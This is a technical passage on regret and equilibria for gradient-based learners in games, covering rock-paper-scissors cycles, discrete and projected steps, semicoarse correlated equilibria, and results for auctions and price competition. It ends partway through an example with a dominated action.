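A player with two actions has a strategy (p, 1 − p), which is a point on a line segment. A closed path on a segment covers every stretch equally often in both directions, so the deviation field's contributions cancel and the circulation is zero. Equivalently, every continuous field on a line, including the field of a curved rule, is a gradient, because every continuous function of one variable has an antiderivative. The triple test gives the same result, since a player with two actions has no triples to check.

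In matching pennies, a player can have zero average regret against a strategy transformation even though the game field has nonzero circulation. The joint strategy (p, q) circles the middle of the unit square, and the circulation of the game field around the largest circle is 2π. But player 1's own strategy only moves back and forth between heads and tails. The transformation that always switches player 1's coin to the other side has deviation field 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of heads, and this is the derivative of p − p². On the largest circle, the gain from switching varies between −1 and 1 and averages zero over a lap, because each of the four combinations of heads and tails comes up a quarter of the time.

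For two actions, another argument holds however the player learns. *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader* attributes it to Monnot and Piliouras (2017). "Always play tails" changes nothing in the rounds where the player already plays tails, so it gains exactly as much as replacing heads with tails. A player with no external regret therefore has no regret against replacing either action with the other, or against any linear rule.

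In rock-paper-scissors, "always play paper" replaces both rock and scissors with paper. On the largest circle, replacing rock gains 1/12 and replacing scissors loses 1/12. External regret includes only the sum of these two changes, which is zero.

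## Carrying the calculation to discrete steps and to the edge of the strategy set

The regret figures so far are for continuous motion, mostly on paths that stay off the edges of the strategy set. Actual learners take finite steps, which in rock-paper-scissors push play outwards until it hits an edge. A simulation therefore has to handle both finite steps and edges.

### Outward drift

Suppose both players have the same displacement z from the centre and update at the same moment with step size η. Their new displacement is z + ηMz. The vector Mz is perpendicular to z and √3 times as long, so

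‖z + ηMz‖² = (1 + 3η²)‖z‖²

Each step follows the tangent to the circle and ends outside it. With η = 0.1, the radius grows by about 1.5% a step. Players who start at radius 0.1 pass the largest circle that fits in the triangle, which has radius 0.408, after 96 steps, during their third lap. They then run into an edge.

The upgrade rule gains 3/2 times the squared radius in every round, which is 0.015 at radius 0.1. Its average gain over the 96 steps is 0.084, more than five times as much. The drift does not show up in regret against a fixed action. The players' payoffs are always 0 when their strategies match, so the total regret against "always play rock" is the change in the probability of rock divided by η, as it would be without drift.

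Smaller steps reduce the drift but do not remove it. Over time τ, the radius grows by a factor of about e^(1.5ητ). To keep the growth below 6% over ten laps, the players need about 36,000 steps at η = 0.001.

They can also shrink their steps as they go. With step size c/√t in round t, the radius grows like t^(1.5c²). For c = 1 the players pass 0.408 after three steps, and for c = 0.1 they would need about 10⁴⁰ steps. Steps that shrink faster, like t^(−3/4), keep the total growth finite, but each lap takes far more rounds than the one before.

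| Updates and step size | Each player's distance from the centre, starting at 0.1 | Rounds in the first lap |
|---|---|---|
| simultaneous, 0.1 | passes 0.408 after 96 steps | 37 |
| simultaneous, 0.1/√t | grows by 18% over ten laps | about 360 |
| simultaneous, 0.1/t^(3/4) | grows by 4% in total | about 9,700 |
| taking turns, 0.1 | stays within 5% of 0.1 | 36 |

### Taking turns

The last row of the table comes from a different order of play. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, let player 1 move first and player 2 respond to player 1's new strategy. They study two-player zero-sum games in which a strategy can be any list of real numbers, so there are no edges. In rock-paper-scissors their conserved quantity is

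‖z₁‖² + ‖z₂‖² + η⟨z₁, Mz₂⟩

The last term is at most √3η/2 times the sum of the first two. With η = 0.1 that is under 9%, so players who start together at radius 0.1 stay well inside the triangle and the result applies to them too. In general, the strategies stay bounded if η is below 2 divided by the largest factor by which the payoff matrix stretches a vector. Here that threshold is 2/√3 ≈ 1.15. The published condition also allows η to equal the threshold, but the inequality then gives no bound and the strategies can grow without limit.

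Each move changes one player's strategy by an amount that depends only on the other's, so it shears the space of joint strategies and preserves volume. Bailey and colleagues use this, and the fact that the strategies stay bounded, to prove Poincaré recurrence. Physicists use the same alternating scheme, known as leapfrogging, to compute planetary orbits over long periods.

Taking turns also removes the error that finite steps add to regret. Player 1 meets each strategy x₂ twice, once before moving from x₁ to x₁′ and once after. Since x₁′ − x₁ = ηMx₂, the gain from playing a fixed strategy a in both meetings is

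⟨2a − x₁ − x₁′, Mx₂⟩ = [‖x₁ − a‖² − ‖x₁′ − a‖²] / η

The right-hand side telescopes exactly, so player 1's total regret against a is at most ‖x₁(0) − a‖²/η, however long play lasts and whatever player 2 does. Bailey and colleagues prove this bound for fixed strategies. The same algebra works for the gradient of any quadratic function, so as long as play stays away from the edges, total regret is also bounded against every linear rule whose deviation field is a gradient.

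With discrete steps, the upgrade rule still leaves a lasting regret of (3/2)⟨z₁, z₂⟩, the continuous-time value from the previous section, for every step size below the limit. Neither player's move changes ⟨z₁, z₂⟩, because z₂ᵀMz₂ and z₁ᵀMz₁ are both zero. The inward part of the deviation field is a gradient and averages to zero, so it adds nothing to the lasting regret. For players who start at the same point, at radius 0.1, the lasting regret is 0.015.

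These results count both meetings. They suit settings in which the learners actually take turns. Bailey and colleagues describe this as common practice in training neural networks, because it avoids storing a copy of the previous parameters.

### Sliding along an edge

At an edge, some directions take the player out of the strategy set. The tangent cone at a strategy contains the directions in which the player can move at least a little way and stay in the set, together with their limits. In the middle of the triangle, it contains every direction whose entries sum to zero. On the edge where the probability of rock is zero, it contains those that also do not lower that probability. The normal cone contains the directions that make an angle of at least 90° with every direction in the tangent cone. Any vector splits into two perpendicular parts, a tangent part in the tangent cone and a normal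 part in the normal cone. Under projected gradient dynamics, the player moves along the tangent part of their utility gradient.

Suppose both rock-paper-scissors players start at the paper corner, where the payoffs are −1 for rock, 0 for paper and 1 for scissors. Rock already has probability zero, so the players move along the edge from paper towards scissors, shifting probability at the rate 1/2. While paper is more likely than scissors, rock loses on average and the gradient pushes the players against the edge. At time 1 they reach the midpoint, where rock breaks even. The inscribed circle touches the edge there, and the players follow it forever. Any pair that starts at the same strategy outside the circle also ends up on it, so its long-run regret against the upgrade rule is 1/4.

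On the edge, the change in h no longer equals the regret. For "always play rock", the distance formula gives a total regret of 1/4 over the slide, because the players end closer to the rock corner than they started. The actual total is −1/2, since rock would have lost on average throughout. The −3/4 difference comes from the normal part of the gradient, which never moves the players but still affects what a deviation earns. As in potential games, that part can only lower the regret against a deviation that stays in the strategy set, so the upper bound from the continuous identity still holds.

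### Deviations that point out of the set

Some deviations leave the strategy set. Once both players in the prisoners' dilemma have settled on defecting, player 1 has no probability of cooperating left to give up. Yet for a deviation that shifts a further δ of probability from cooperating to defecting, the inner product with the gradient still gives a gain of δ per unit of time, forever. The deviation must therefore be projected too. Its tangent part here is zero, so the false gain disappears.

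Let v be the player's utility gradient and let Π take the tangent part of a vector at the player's current strategy. Ahunbay proves that

⟨Π[∇h], v⟩ ≤ ⟨∇h, Π[v]⟩

at almost every moment of play. The left side is the gain from a small shift along ∇h, projected where necessary. The right side is the rate at which h changes, because Π[v] is the player's velocity. Averaging over a run of length T shows that regret is at most [h(x(T)) − h(x(0))]/T, as it was away from the edges.

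The inequality follows from splitting ∇h and v into tangent and normal parts. Both sides contain the product of the tangent parts. The left side also contains the tangent part of ∇h times the normal part of v, which is never positive. The right side also contains the normal part of ∇h times the player's velocity, which is nonzero only when the player is leaving an edge while ∇h points outward across it. The player then stays off that edge for some time, so such moments are too few to affect the average.

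Ahunbay and Bichler call h tangential if its gradient lies in the tangent cone everywhere, so no projection is needed. For mixed strategies, this means a shift along the gradient preserves total probability and never lowers a probability that is already zero. The deviation field of a linear strategy transformation always meets these conditions, because Px is itself a strategy. Conversely, if h is quadratic and tangential, a small enough shift along its gradient is a linear strategy transformation.

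### Bounds for projected steps

For discrete learners, Ahunbay joins the strategies into a continuous curve. Between rounds, the curve runs through the points that shorter steps would have reached, each projected back onto the strategy set. On a simplex or a cube, its velocity is exactly the tangent part of the gradient from the start of the step. The only error comes from using this gradient throughout the step. The gradient is off by order η for a time of order η, so each step adds an error of order η². A smoothly curved boundary adds another error of the same order.

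In a chaotic game the curve may end up far from the true continuous motion, but the bound depends only on the curve's velocity at each point.

With steps C/√t, the average regret against ∇h, per unit of shift, is at most a constant times

(1/√T)(4d/C + C)

if every round has equal weight, where d is the diameter of the set of joint strategies. The constant depends on the size of ∇h and on how quickly the players' gradients change. If each round has weight proportional to its step size, as in continuous time, the C in the bracket becomes C ln(T)/4 and the other term halves.

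These bounds hold even if a player's payoff is not concave in their own strategy. As in continuous time, all players whose strategies h depends on must use the same step size, and the other players may play arbitrarily.

For tangential functions, Ahunbay and Bichler state a bound for the rounds themselves, without the curve. The average regret is at most a constant times

(1/T)(1/η_T + 1/η₁ + Σ η_t)

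This is why the step size should shrink, but not too fast. With a constant step η, the sum averages to order η however large T is. With steps like 1/t, the first term stays at 1. With steps like 1/√t, both terms shrink at the rate 1/√T.

### The proximal regret proof

*Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* reaches the same rate by a shorter route that needs neither curves nor tangent cones. It considers one player who faces an arbitrary sequence of convex loss functions, which an adversary may choose. In a game, the loss is the negative of the payoff. The deviations come from functions f on the strategy set, which need not be convex or even continuous. For each strategy x, the deviation p(x) is the point y that minimises

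f(y) + ½‖y − x‖²

This point balances a low value of f against a short distance from x. If f is zero at one strategy and infinite elsewhere, p always returns that strategy. If f is zero on a set of strategies and infinite outside it, p returns the point of the set nearest to x.

The proof follows the minimum value itself, known as the Moreau envelope, which we can write as m(x). Let v be the negative of the loss gradient in the current round. The player moves from x to x′, the projection of x + ηv onto the strategy set. Then

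m(x′) ≤ f(p) + ½‖x′ − p‖² ≤ f(p) + ½‖x + ηv − p‖² = m(x) − η⟨p − x, v⟩ + ½η²‖v‖²

where p = p(x). The first inequality holds because p is still available at x′, though it may no longer be the best choice there. The second holds because p is already in the strategy set, and projecting onto a convex set cannot take a point further from anything in the set. This one inequality deals with every edge and corner.

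Rearranging shows that the gain ⟨p − x, v⟩ is at most [m(x) − m(x′)]/η + ½η‖v‖². The envelope terms telescope even though p changes from round to round. The usual proof for external regret tracks the distance to a fixed strategy, so some terms do not cancel when the target moves.

If the set has diameter D, the gradients have length at most G and the step size is fixed at D/(G√T), the total regret over T rounds is at most GD√T. In rock-paper-scissors, D and G are both √2. The coin rule, which mixes rock and scissors evenly and keeps paper, is one of the deviations this bound covers, so total regret against it is at most 2√T. Over 40,000 rounds, the average regret is at most 0.01.

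A symmetric affine rule x → Ax + b is one of these deviations if A has no negative eigenvalues. Swapping two actions gives the eigenvalue −1, so the proof first dilutes the rule by applying it with probability 1/(1 + ‖A‖) and otherwise leaving the strategy alone. Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. The diluted rule qualifies, and regret against the original is 1 + ‖A‖ times larger. With steps 1/√t the total is at most

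(1 + ‖A‖)(2D² + G²)√T

where D is now the radius of a ball around the origin that contains the strategy set. For mixed strategies this is at most 2(2 + G²)√T, or 8√T in rock-paper-scissors. The upgrade rule stays asymmetric however much one dilutes it, so the proof says nothing about it.

No algorithm can improve on the √T rate against an adversary. But if every player in a smooth game with concave payoffs uses optimistic gradient descent, which uses the previous gradient to predict the next one, each player's total regret is of order T^(1/4). This result covers only convex f.

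### Constant steps in zero-sum games

With a constant step η, the general bound allows total regret against an arbitrary opponent to grow in proportion to ηT. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) prove that external regret is only of order √T, for any constant step, in two-by-two zero-sum games whose only equilibrium has each player using both actions. Their players are the score-keeping learners from the section on cycles, who match projected gradient ascent except at the edges of the strategy set.

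The proof uses the outward drift. After finitely many rounds, at least one player is always using a single action. The scores keep spiralling outwards, gaining a constant amount of energy on each turn. Each turn takes a number of rounds proportional to the energy, so k turns take about k² rounds. Strategies change in only a bounded number of rounds per turn, and only those changes add to the bound on regret, so after T rounds the bound grows like k, or √T. The average strategies converge to the exact equilibrium.

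*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) extends this to rock-paper-scissors games with any number of actions, arranged in a ring so that each beats one neighbour and loses to the other. Both players must start from the same strategy, and the constant step must exceed a threshold that depends on the payoffs and that strategy. From (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) in the ordinary game, a step above 4 sends both players to the paper corner on the first update. They then go round the corners in a fixed order, staying longer at each successive corner, and external regret is of order √T from almost every starting strategy. Whether regret is also of order √T for every smaller constant step is an open question.

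Both players are at the same corner almost all the time, so the upgrade rule would have won nearly every round. Although their external regret is low, their average regret against the upgrade rule approaches 1, compared with 1/4 on the inscribed circle. Players who project after each step behave differently. With η = 0.1, they stay between radii 0.41 and 0.47, and their average regret against the upgrade rule is about 0.28. Anyone reporting a simulation should therefore state which of the two algorithms they ran.

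### Signs of a bad simulation

The simplest check is to record ‖z₁‖² + ‖z₂‖², which the continuous motion keeps constant away from the edges. If it rises steadily, the step is too large. A simulation that starts at radius 0.1 with η = 0.1 eventually gives a regret of about 0.28 against the upgrade rule, instead of the correct 0.015 for the continuous cycle. If the step is small enough, halving it and doubling the number of rounds should barely change the answer.

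Weighting rounds wrongly can also distort the measured regret. If two players start at radius 0.05 and use step size 1/t, their radius settles near 0.23, and each lap ends at a round number about 38 times the previous lap's. With equal weights, the average gain from "always play rock" then keeps swinging between about −0.16 and 0.16. It goes to zero if round t has weight 1/t. When players take turns, they meet each opposing strategy twice, and both meetings must count. With η = 0.1, using only the meetings before player 1 moves overstates the regret against the upgrade rule by about 15%.

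A run can also be too short to separate lasting regret from regret that vanishes. Two thirds of the way round the first lap of the continuous circle through (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), average regret is 0.10 against "always play scissors" and 0.0625 against the upgrade rule, so the regret that will vanish is the larger of the two. Ten laps later, regret against "always play scissors" has dropped to 0.0065, while regret against the upgrade rule is still 0.0625. With steps 0.1/√t, ten laps take about 33,000 rounds, so the number of completed laps is a better guide than the number of rounds to whether a run is long enough.

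## Deciding which guarantees gradient learners can claim

To turn vanishing regret into a statement about equilibrium, record how often each combination of actions comes up. Let σ(a) be the average, over the run, of the probability that the players draw the combination a. For two of a player's actions a and b, let G(a → b) be the average gain from playing b in every round in which the player draws a, with everything else unchanged. A linear rule that replaces a with b with probability P(a → b) then has an average regret of

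Σ P(a → b) G(a → b)

where the sum runs over all pairs of different actions. The table of σ therefore fixes the regret against every linear rule. If a regret tends to zero or below, σ satisfies the matching inequality in the limit.

### Coarse, semicoarse and correlated equilibrium

The distribution σ is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains from a constant rule, and a correlated equilibrium if no player gains from any linear rule. It is a semicoarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains from a linear rule that passes the triple test, meaning that its deviation field is a gradient. Ahunbay and Bichler show that every limit of the time-averaged play of projected gradient learners is semicoarse, provided their step sizes shrink to zero more slowly than 1/t. The players can use different step sizes.

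An equilibrium concept that forbids gains from more rules allows fewer distributions. All constant rules pass the triple test, and the rules that pass it are only some of the linear rules, so every correlated equilibrium is semicoarse and every semicoarse equilibrium is coarse. Ahunbay and Bichler reverse the first inclusion in their introduction and again after their definition, although their own construction of cycles with lasting regret contradicts the reversed version. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026), which both of them later co-wrote, gives the correct order.

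The table for the largest rock-paper-scissors circle shows that the first inclusion can be strict. A linear rule with imbalance K gains K/12 on this table, so rules that pass the triple test gain nothing and the table is semicoarse. Replacing rock with paper gains 1/12, so the table is not a correlated equilibrium. If every player has only two actions, the three sets coincide.

### The rules gradient learners are safe against

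Infinitely many rules pass the triple test, but Ahunbay and Bichler prove that two kinds generate all the others:

- Choose a set of actions. Replace each action in it with an even mixture of all the actions outside it, and keep the rest.
- Choose a cycle of actions. Replace each action on it with one of its two neighbours, each with probability 1/2, and keep the rest.

"Always play paper" is of the first kind, with rock and scissors as the chosen set. A cycle of two actions swaps them.

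A short argument shows why this is enough. The earlier proof of the triple test gave each action b a number q(b). For any two actions a and b, a rule that passes the test satisfies

P(a → b) − P(b → a) = q(b) − q(a)

Suppose q(b) > q(a). Then P(a → b) = P(b → a) + q(b) − q(a). A swap of a and b accounts for P(b → a), because it moves the same probability in both directions. The remaining q(b) − q(a) comes from a set of rules, one for each s. Rule s keeps the s actions with the highest q and replaces every other action with an even mixture of those s. Its weight is s times the gap in q between the action ranked s and the next one down, so it moves exactly that gap from each replaced action to each kept one. The gaps between a and b add up to q(b) − q(a).

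The same argument shortens the list. Moving each action on a cycle half to each neighbour gains exactly half the sum of the gains from swapping each neighbouring pair, so cycles of three or more actions add no new condition. A player with ten actions has 556,059 cycles, counting pairs, but only the 45 swaps need checking. Rules of the first kind can't be reduced this way, and there are 1,022 of them for ten actions.

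### Checking a distribution with a linear program

Even the shortened list doubles with each extra action, so Ahunbay and Bichler check the condition indirectly. Their linear program has a simple reading. For each player, look for a number r(a → b) for every pair of different actions, such that

G(a → b) ≤ r(a → b)

The three kinds of equilibrium differ only in which numbers r they permit.

| Equilibrium | Conditions on r |
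|---|---|
| correlated | every r(a → b) is zero |
| semicoarse | r(a → b) = −r(b → a), and the numbers into each action sum to zero |
| coarse | the numbers into each action sum to zero |

The semicoarse conditions describe a flow that runs in closed loops among the actions, so each action's inflow equals its outflow. If such a flow exists, swapping actions a and b gains at most r(a → b) + r(b → a) = 0. A rule that moves one set of actions to an even mixture of the rest gains at most a multiple of the net flow between the two sets, which is also zero. Linear programming duality gives the converse. On the rock-paper-scissors table, a flow of r = 1/12 from each action to the one that beats it matches every gain exactly.

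With three actions, the flow can follow only one loop, the triangle joining them. The condition is then that the gain from any replacement in one direction around the triangle, plus the gain from any replacement in the other direction, is at most zero. This gives nine inequalities, one for each of the three swaps and the six set rules.

The program's unknowns are σ, the flows and the slack in each inequality. For two players with ten actions each, it has 370 variables and 201 equations, and its size grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The program can be used to maximise the total probability of a set of outcomes over all semicoarse σ. If the maximum is zero, gradient learners abandon those outcomes.

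The dual program searches for positive weights on rules that certify this. At every combination of actions, the players' weighted gains must add up to at least 1 if that combination is a listed outcome and at least 0 otherwise. The average probability of the listed outcomes is then at most the weighted sum of the players' regrets, which gives a convergence rate as well as a limit. Ahunbay and Bichler found that solvers handle the dual more reliably than the primal.

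The smallest example has two rows and three columns. Player 1 chooses the row and always earns 0. Player 2 chooses the column and earns the amounts shown.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the players draw (T, L), (B, R), (T, M) and (B, M) with probability 1/4 each. Player 2 earns 1/2 on average, and no fixed column would earn more, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium even though player 2 plays M half the time.

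Replacing M with an even mixture of L and R gains player 2 1/2 in every round in which they play M, whatever player 1 does. This rule is on the list, so M has probability zero in every semicoarse equilibrium. The certificate is that one rule with weight 2. Gradient dynamics give the same result, since player 2's probability of M falls at a rate of at least 1/3 until it reaches zero, which takes at most 3 units of time. The same reasoning rules out any action that does worse than an even mixture of all the player's other actions, whatever the opponents do.

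### Price competition and first-price auctions

In Bertrand competition, firms that sell the same product each post a price. The firm with the lowest price serves the whole market, and firms that tie for the lowest price share it. Ahunbay and Bichler restrict prices to multiples of 1/n from 0 to 1.

Coarse equilibrium permits prices well above cost here. Suppose two firms have zero costs, demand at price p is 1 − p, and both firms always post the same price, drawn between 0 and 1/4 with density 1/√p. This is a coarse equilibrium because each firm earns 0.0354 on average, more than the 0.0331 it would earn by switching to the best fixed price. (Ahunbay and Bichler print the upper limit as 1/2, but this density only integrates to 1 if the limit is 1/4.) Ahunbay and Bichler also used the linear program with n = 50 to find the semicoarse equilibrium furthest from the competitive price of zero,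 and in that equilibrium both firms always post 1/50.

Their general theorem assumes that at least two firms share the lowest cost, and that the profit of a firm serving the whole market is strictly concave in its price above that cost. Every outcome with positive probability in a semicoarse equilibrium is then a pure Nash equilibrium, and at least two of the lowest-cost firms price at cost or one step above it. If the profit is concave but not necessarily strictly concave, the result requires three lowest-cost firms.

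A small calculation explains these numbers. Let Π(j) be the profit from serving the whole market at j steps above the lowest cost. If the lowest posted price is ℓ steps above cost, all the firms together earn at most Π(ℓ). Suppose each lowest-cost firm separately considers a rule from the list that replaces any price outside the ℓ − 1 prices just above cost with one of those prices, picked at random. Any of them undercuts the market, so each firm would earn the average of Π(1), …, Π(ℓ − 1). Strict concavity and Π(0) = 0 give Π(j) + Π(ℓ − j) > Π(ℓ) for each j, so this average exceeds half of Π(ℓ). With two firms, the gains therefore add up to more than zero.

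If demand does not depend on the price, Π(j) is proportional to j and the average is exactly half. At ℓ = 4, two firms together earn 4 units, and the deviations would earn them 2 each, so they gain nothing. With three firms, the deviations would earn them 6 in total instead of 4.

The proof must also combine the rules for different ℓ, because a rule aimed at very low prices can lose money when the market price is high. It sets the weights from the lowest price upwards, making each new weight large enough to cover the losses from earlier rules. The new rule does not change the prices of firms that already post one of its target prices, so it causes no losses at lower market prices.

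A first-price auction is equivalent to the pricing game with fixed demand, since bidding j steps below one's value earns the same as pricing j steps above cost. Therefore, when at least three bidders share the highest value, every outcome in a semicoarse equilibrium is a pure Nash equilibrium, and at least two of these bidders bid their value or one step less. *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* notes that the auction is then fully efficient, while coarse equilibria can waste some of the value. With only two such bidders, the linear program still finds semicoarse equilibria far from the Nash equilibrium.

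### Copies of actions and the spacing of bids

Respacing the bids fixes the problem when there are two bidders. Suppose both have a value of 1 and can bid 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. If both bid 0.6, each earns 0.2 on average, and a bidder who switches to an even mixture of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 also earns 0.2. Squaring every bid makes the grid finer near zero. The bid 0.6 becomes 0.36, and tying there earns 0.32, while switching to an even mixture of 0.49, 0.64 and 0.81 earns 0.353. The margin below the bidder's value is now a strictly concave function of the position on the grid, so the argument for two firms applies. In Ahunbay and Bichler's numerical solutions for n = 50, the bids are on the top two grid points.

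Duplicating actions has a similar effect. If a game includes w copies of an action, gradient dynamics change the copies' total probability w times as fast, relative to a payoff average that counts every copy. The rules on the list also change, because an even mixture over the copies gives a repeated action more weight. For example, suppose the bids 1, 2 and 3 steps below the value have 1, 2 and 3 copies. A bidder 4 steps below who switches to a random copy earns an average of 14/6 ≈ 2.33 steps, compared with 2 from tying. Ahunbay and Bichler prove that gradient learners reach a Nash equilibrium with only two top bidders if lower bids have more copies.

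Adding copies of an action doesn't change coarse or correlated equilibria, since the gain from replacing one action with another doesn't depend on the number of copies. Semicoarse equilibria do change, because the copies change the learning itself. Anyone using these theorems therefore needs to apply them to the exact list of actions the learners use, including redundant ones.

### Whether the class can be larger

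*Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader* drops the restriction to linear rules. For gradient descent, total regret over T rounds is of order √T against any sufficiently smooth rule whose deviation field is a gradient. As shown earlier, if the field has nonzero circulation around some loop, an opponent can make regret grow in proportion to T.

This settles the question when the rules are continuous and an adversary may choose the payoffs, because a continuous field on a convex set either is a gradient or has circulation around some loop. There are still three ways to claim more. The first is to use discontinuous rules, since the proximal proof in the previous section covers some of them, such as moving to the nearest point of a set that isn't convex. The second is to restrict the game, since regret against every rule vanishes in a potential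 game. The third is to use functions of several players' strategies, which give guarantees on sums of regrets when those players learn at the same speed.

The answer also depends on the learner. Consider swapping rock and paper, which the player chooses with probabilities r and p. If d is rock's payoff minus paper's, the swap gains (p − r)d. Under gradient learning away from the edges, r − p grows at rate d, so the total regret depends only on the endpoints, as it did for the coin rule. Under exponential weights, ln(r/p) grows at rate d instead. The factor p − r depends on the sum r + p as well as on the ratio r/p, so the total regret depends on the path. While r < p, an adversary can raise the ratio when the sum is large and lower it when the sum is small, and each such loop adds regret.

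For exponential weights, the triple test uses logarithms. With three or more actions, a linear rule then passes only if each action receives the same probability from every other action. Such a rule is a scaled combination of constant rules, so among linear rules exponential weights guarantees only coarse equilibrium. Ahunbay and Bichler had expected semicoarse guarantees to fail for such learners.

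*Exact-Form Regret* also distinguishes mirror descent from follow-the-regularized-leader. With a constant step size, the two coincide away from the edges. At an edge, follow-the-regularized-leader's scores keep changing while its strategy stays fixed, so a rule must pass a stricter test than under mirror descent. The paper constructs a rule with regret of order √T under mirror descent but of order T under follow-the-regularized-leader.

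### Cubic potentials in first-price auctions

Ahunbay and Bichler's auction results stop at two top bidders because every useful linear rule breaks even there. Ahunbay and colleagues get past this limit with cubic functions, whose gradients give quadratic rules. If a player uses three actions with probabilities r, s and p, one such function is the product rsp, and its rule moves probability towards the action the player currently uses least.

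A quadratic rule's regret depends on the player's mixed strategies, but the table σ records only the actions drawn from them, so the linear program on σ can't include that regret. Ahunbay and colleagues instead look for a function h that rises along play at a rate at least equal to the probability that someone makes one of a list of bids. Because h is bounded, the average probability of those bids tends to zero.

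They then delete these bids and look for a new function on the smaller game. This later function may decrease while the deleted bids are still in use. The argument still works if the later function extends to the full game so that its rule never moves probability to or from a deleted bid. The functions from all the stages can then be combined into a single function for the whole game by giving the later ones small enough positive weights.

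Finding cubic functions is hard because checking whether a candidate always keeps probabilities non-negative leads to a problem that is co-NP-hard in general. Ahunbay and colleagues therefore use a subfamily obtained with a perturbation argument.

Suppose the bidders' values are whole numbers v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … and each bidder bids whole numbers below their value. If the top two bidders use projected gradient ascent, then in the long run the winner's average value is at least v₁ − 2 and the seller's average revenue is at least v₂ − 2, whatever the others do. These bounds hold however many bidders tie for the highest value. If v₁ is more than v₂ + 2, the averages converge to v₁ and v₂, so with top values of 100 and 90 the seller's average revenue converges to 90.

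| Game | Condition | Long-run average outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand competition | two lowest-cost firms, strictly concave profit | pure Nash equilibria | Ahunbay and Bichler |
| Bertrand competition | three lowest-cost firms, concave profit | pure Nash equilibria | Ahunbay and Bichler |
| first-price auction | three top bidders | pure Nash equilibria | Ahunbay and Bichler |
| first-price auction | two top bidders, more copies of lower bids | Nash equilibria | Ahunbay and Bichler |
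| first-price auction | the top two bidders use gradient ascent | value at least v₁ − 2, revenue at least v₂ − 2 | Ahunbay and colleagues |

### Bidders with private values

The bidders' values in these auctions are fixed throughout the run, whereas Bürgermeister and colleagues study bidders who draw a new private value each round. Each learner keeps a separate mixture of bids for each value it might have, and updates each mixture with its own gradient. Their Bayesian semicoarse equilibrium is a joint distribution over values and bids under which no bidder gains from a rule that passes the triple test. The rule may differ from one value to another. A linear program of polynomial size again describes the set of these equilibria.

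In the symmetric model with continuous bids, the auction has a unique equilibrium. If two bidders draw values from the Beta(2,1) distribution, which makes high values more likely, each bids two thirds of their value in equilibrium. For such distributions, coarse equilibria can stay far from this equilibrium even when the grid of bids is very fine. In many of the cases Bürgermeister and colleagues computed, the semicoarse set shrank towards the unique equilibrium as the grid became finer. They offer this as an explanation for why gradient learners do well in simulated auctions, and say a full convergence theory has yet to be developed.

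### Strictly dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the opponents do. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, object that equilibrium sets of this kind still allow such actions, and that low regret is therefore no evidence of sensible play.

Their example for coarse equilibrium has two drivers and two roads. Using a road costs 1 alone and 2 if both drivers choose it, and each driver can also pay a pointless toll of ε, with 0 < ε < 1/2. Suppose the drivers always take different roads, with a fair coin flip deciding who takes which, and always pay the toll. Each pays 1 + ε, while sticking to one road without the toll would cost 1.5 on average, so this is a coarse equilibrium. Yet every action played is strictly dominated by taking the same road without the toll.

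Semicoarse equilibrium excludes outcomes in which drivers always pay an avoidable toll. Swapping "road 1 with toll" and "road 1 without toll" would save them ε whenever they take road 1, and it would never add a toll because they never skip it. More generally, if one action beats another by the same margin whatever the other players do, a player has positive regret for not swapping them whenever the worse action is more likely than the better one. A dominated action of this kind can therefore never be played more than half the time.

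A strictly dominated action can still take a large share of play in a semicoarse equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues give an example with three actions, A, A⁻ and C. Two players each earn 1 if both choose from A and A⁻ or both choose C, and 0 otherwise. Choosing A⁻ lowers a player's payoff by 0.2, so A strictly dominates it. Suppose both players always draw the same action, A with probability 0.4, A⁻ with 0.2 and C with 0.4. Replacing A⁻ with A gains 0.04, and replacing A with A⁻ loses 0.08. A flow of between 0.04 and 0.08 round the loop from A⁻ to A to C and back satisfies all the inequalities, so the distribution is a semicoarse equilibrium. The rule that replaces only A⁻ fails the triple test, and the rules that pass it lose more elsewhere than they gain. For example, "Always play A" gives up the profitable rounds with C. The largest share that A⁻ can have in any semicoarse equilibrium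 of this game is 5/11.

Piliouras and colleagues say that proximal correlated equilibria admit the same distribution, because the two sets coincide. That holds if the proximal rules come only from quadratic functions. For a counterexample with another function, let f be 0 at A, 0.1 at C and infinite everywhere else. Applied to the actions the players draw, its proximal rule replaces A⁻ with A, keeps the other two, and gains 0.04. *Exact-Form Regret* proves more generally that when a distribution has finitely many points, gradient-field rules suffice to force full correlated equilibrium. This doesn't help gradient learners, because their guarantees apply to the mixed strategies they hold. The gain from changing a mixture equals the average gain from changing each action drawn from it only when the rule is linear.

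A different potential answers the objection for this game. The players' shared payoff, minus 0.2 for each player who chooses A⁻, changes by exactly a player's gain when that player alone changes action, so the game is a potential game. As shown earlier, gradient learners who move at the same speed then have vanishing regret against every rule, including replacing A⁻ with A. That regret is 0.2 times the average probability of A⁻, so this average goes to zero. The potential has a range of 1.2, and the earlier bound puts the average below 8% by T = 10,000. The semicoarse set does not capture this because it uses only functions of one player's strategy.

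Higher-degree potentials cannot remove dominated actions in every game, because gradient learners sometimes do keep playing them. Ahunbay and colleagues note this, and a game with three players shows how it happens. Players 2 and 3 play matching pennies for stakes of 1/2, with each strategy written as a pair (p, 1 − p), and start on the largest circle that fits. Player 2's probability of heads is then 1/2 + ½ cos t. Player 1 has three actions:

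- A earns 1 if player 2 shows heads and −1 if player 2 shows tails.
- A⁻ earns 0.1 less than A in both cases.
- C always earns 0.

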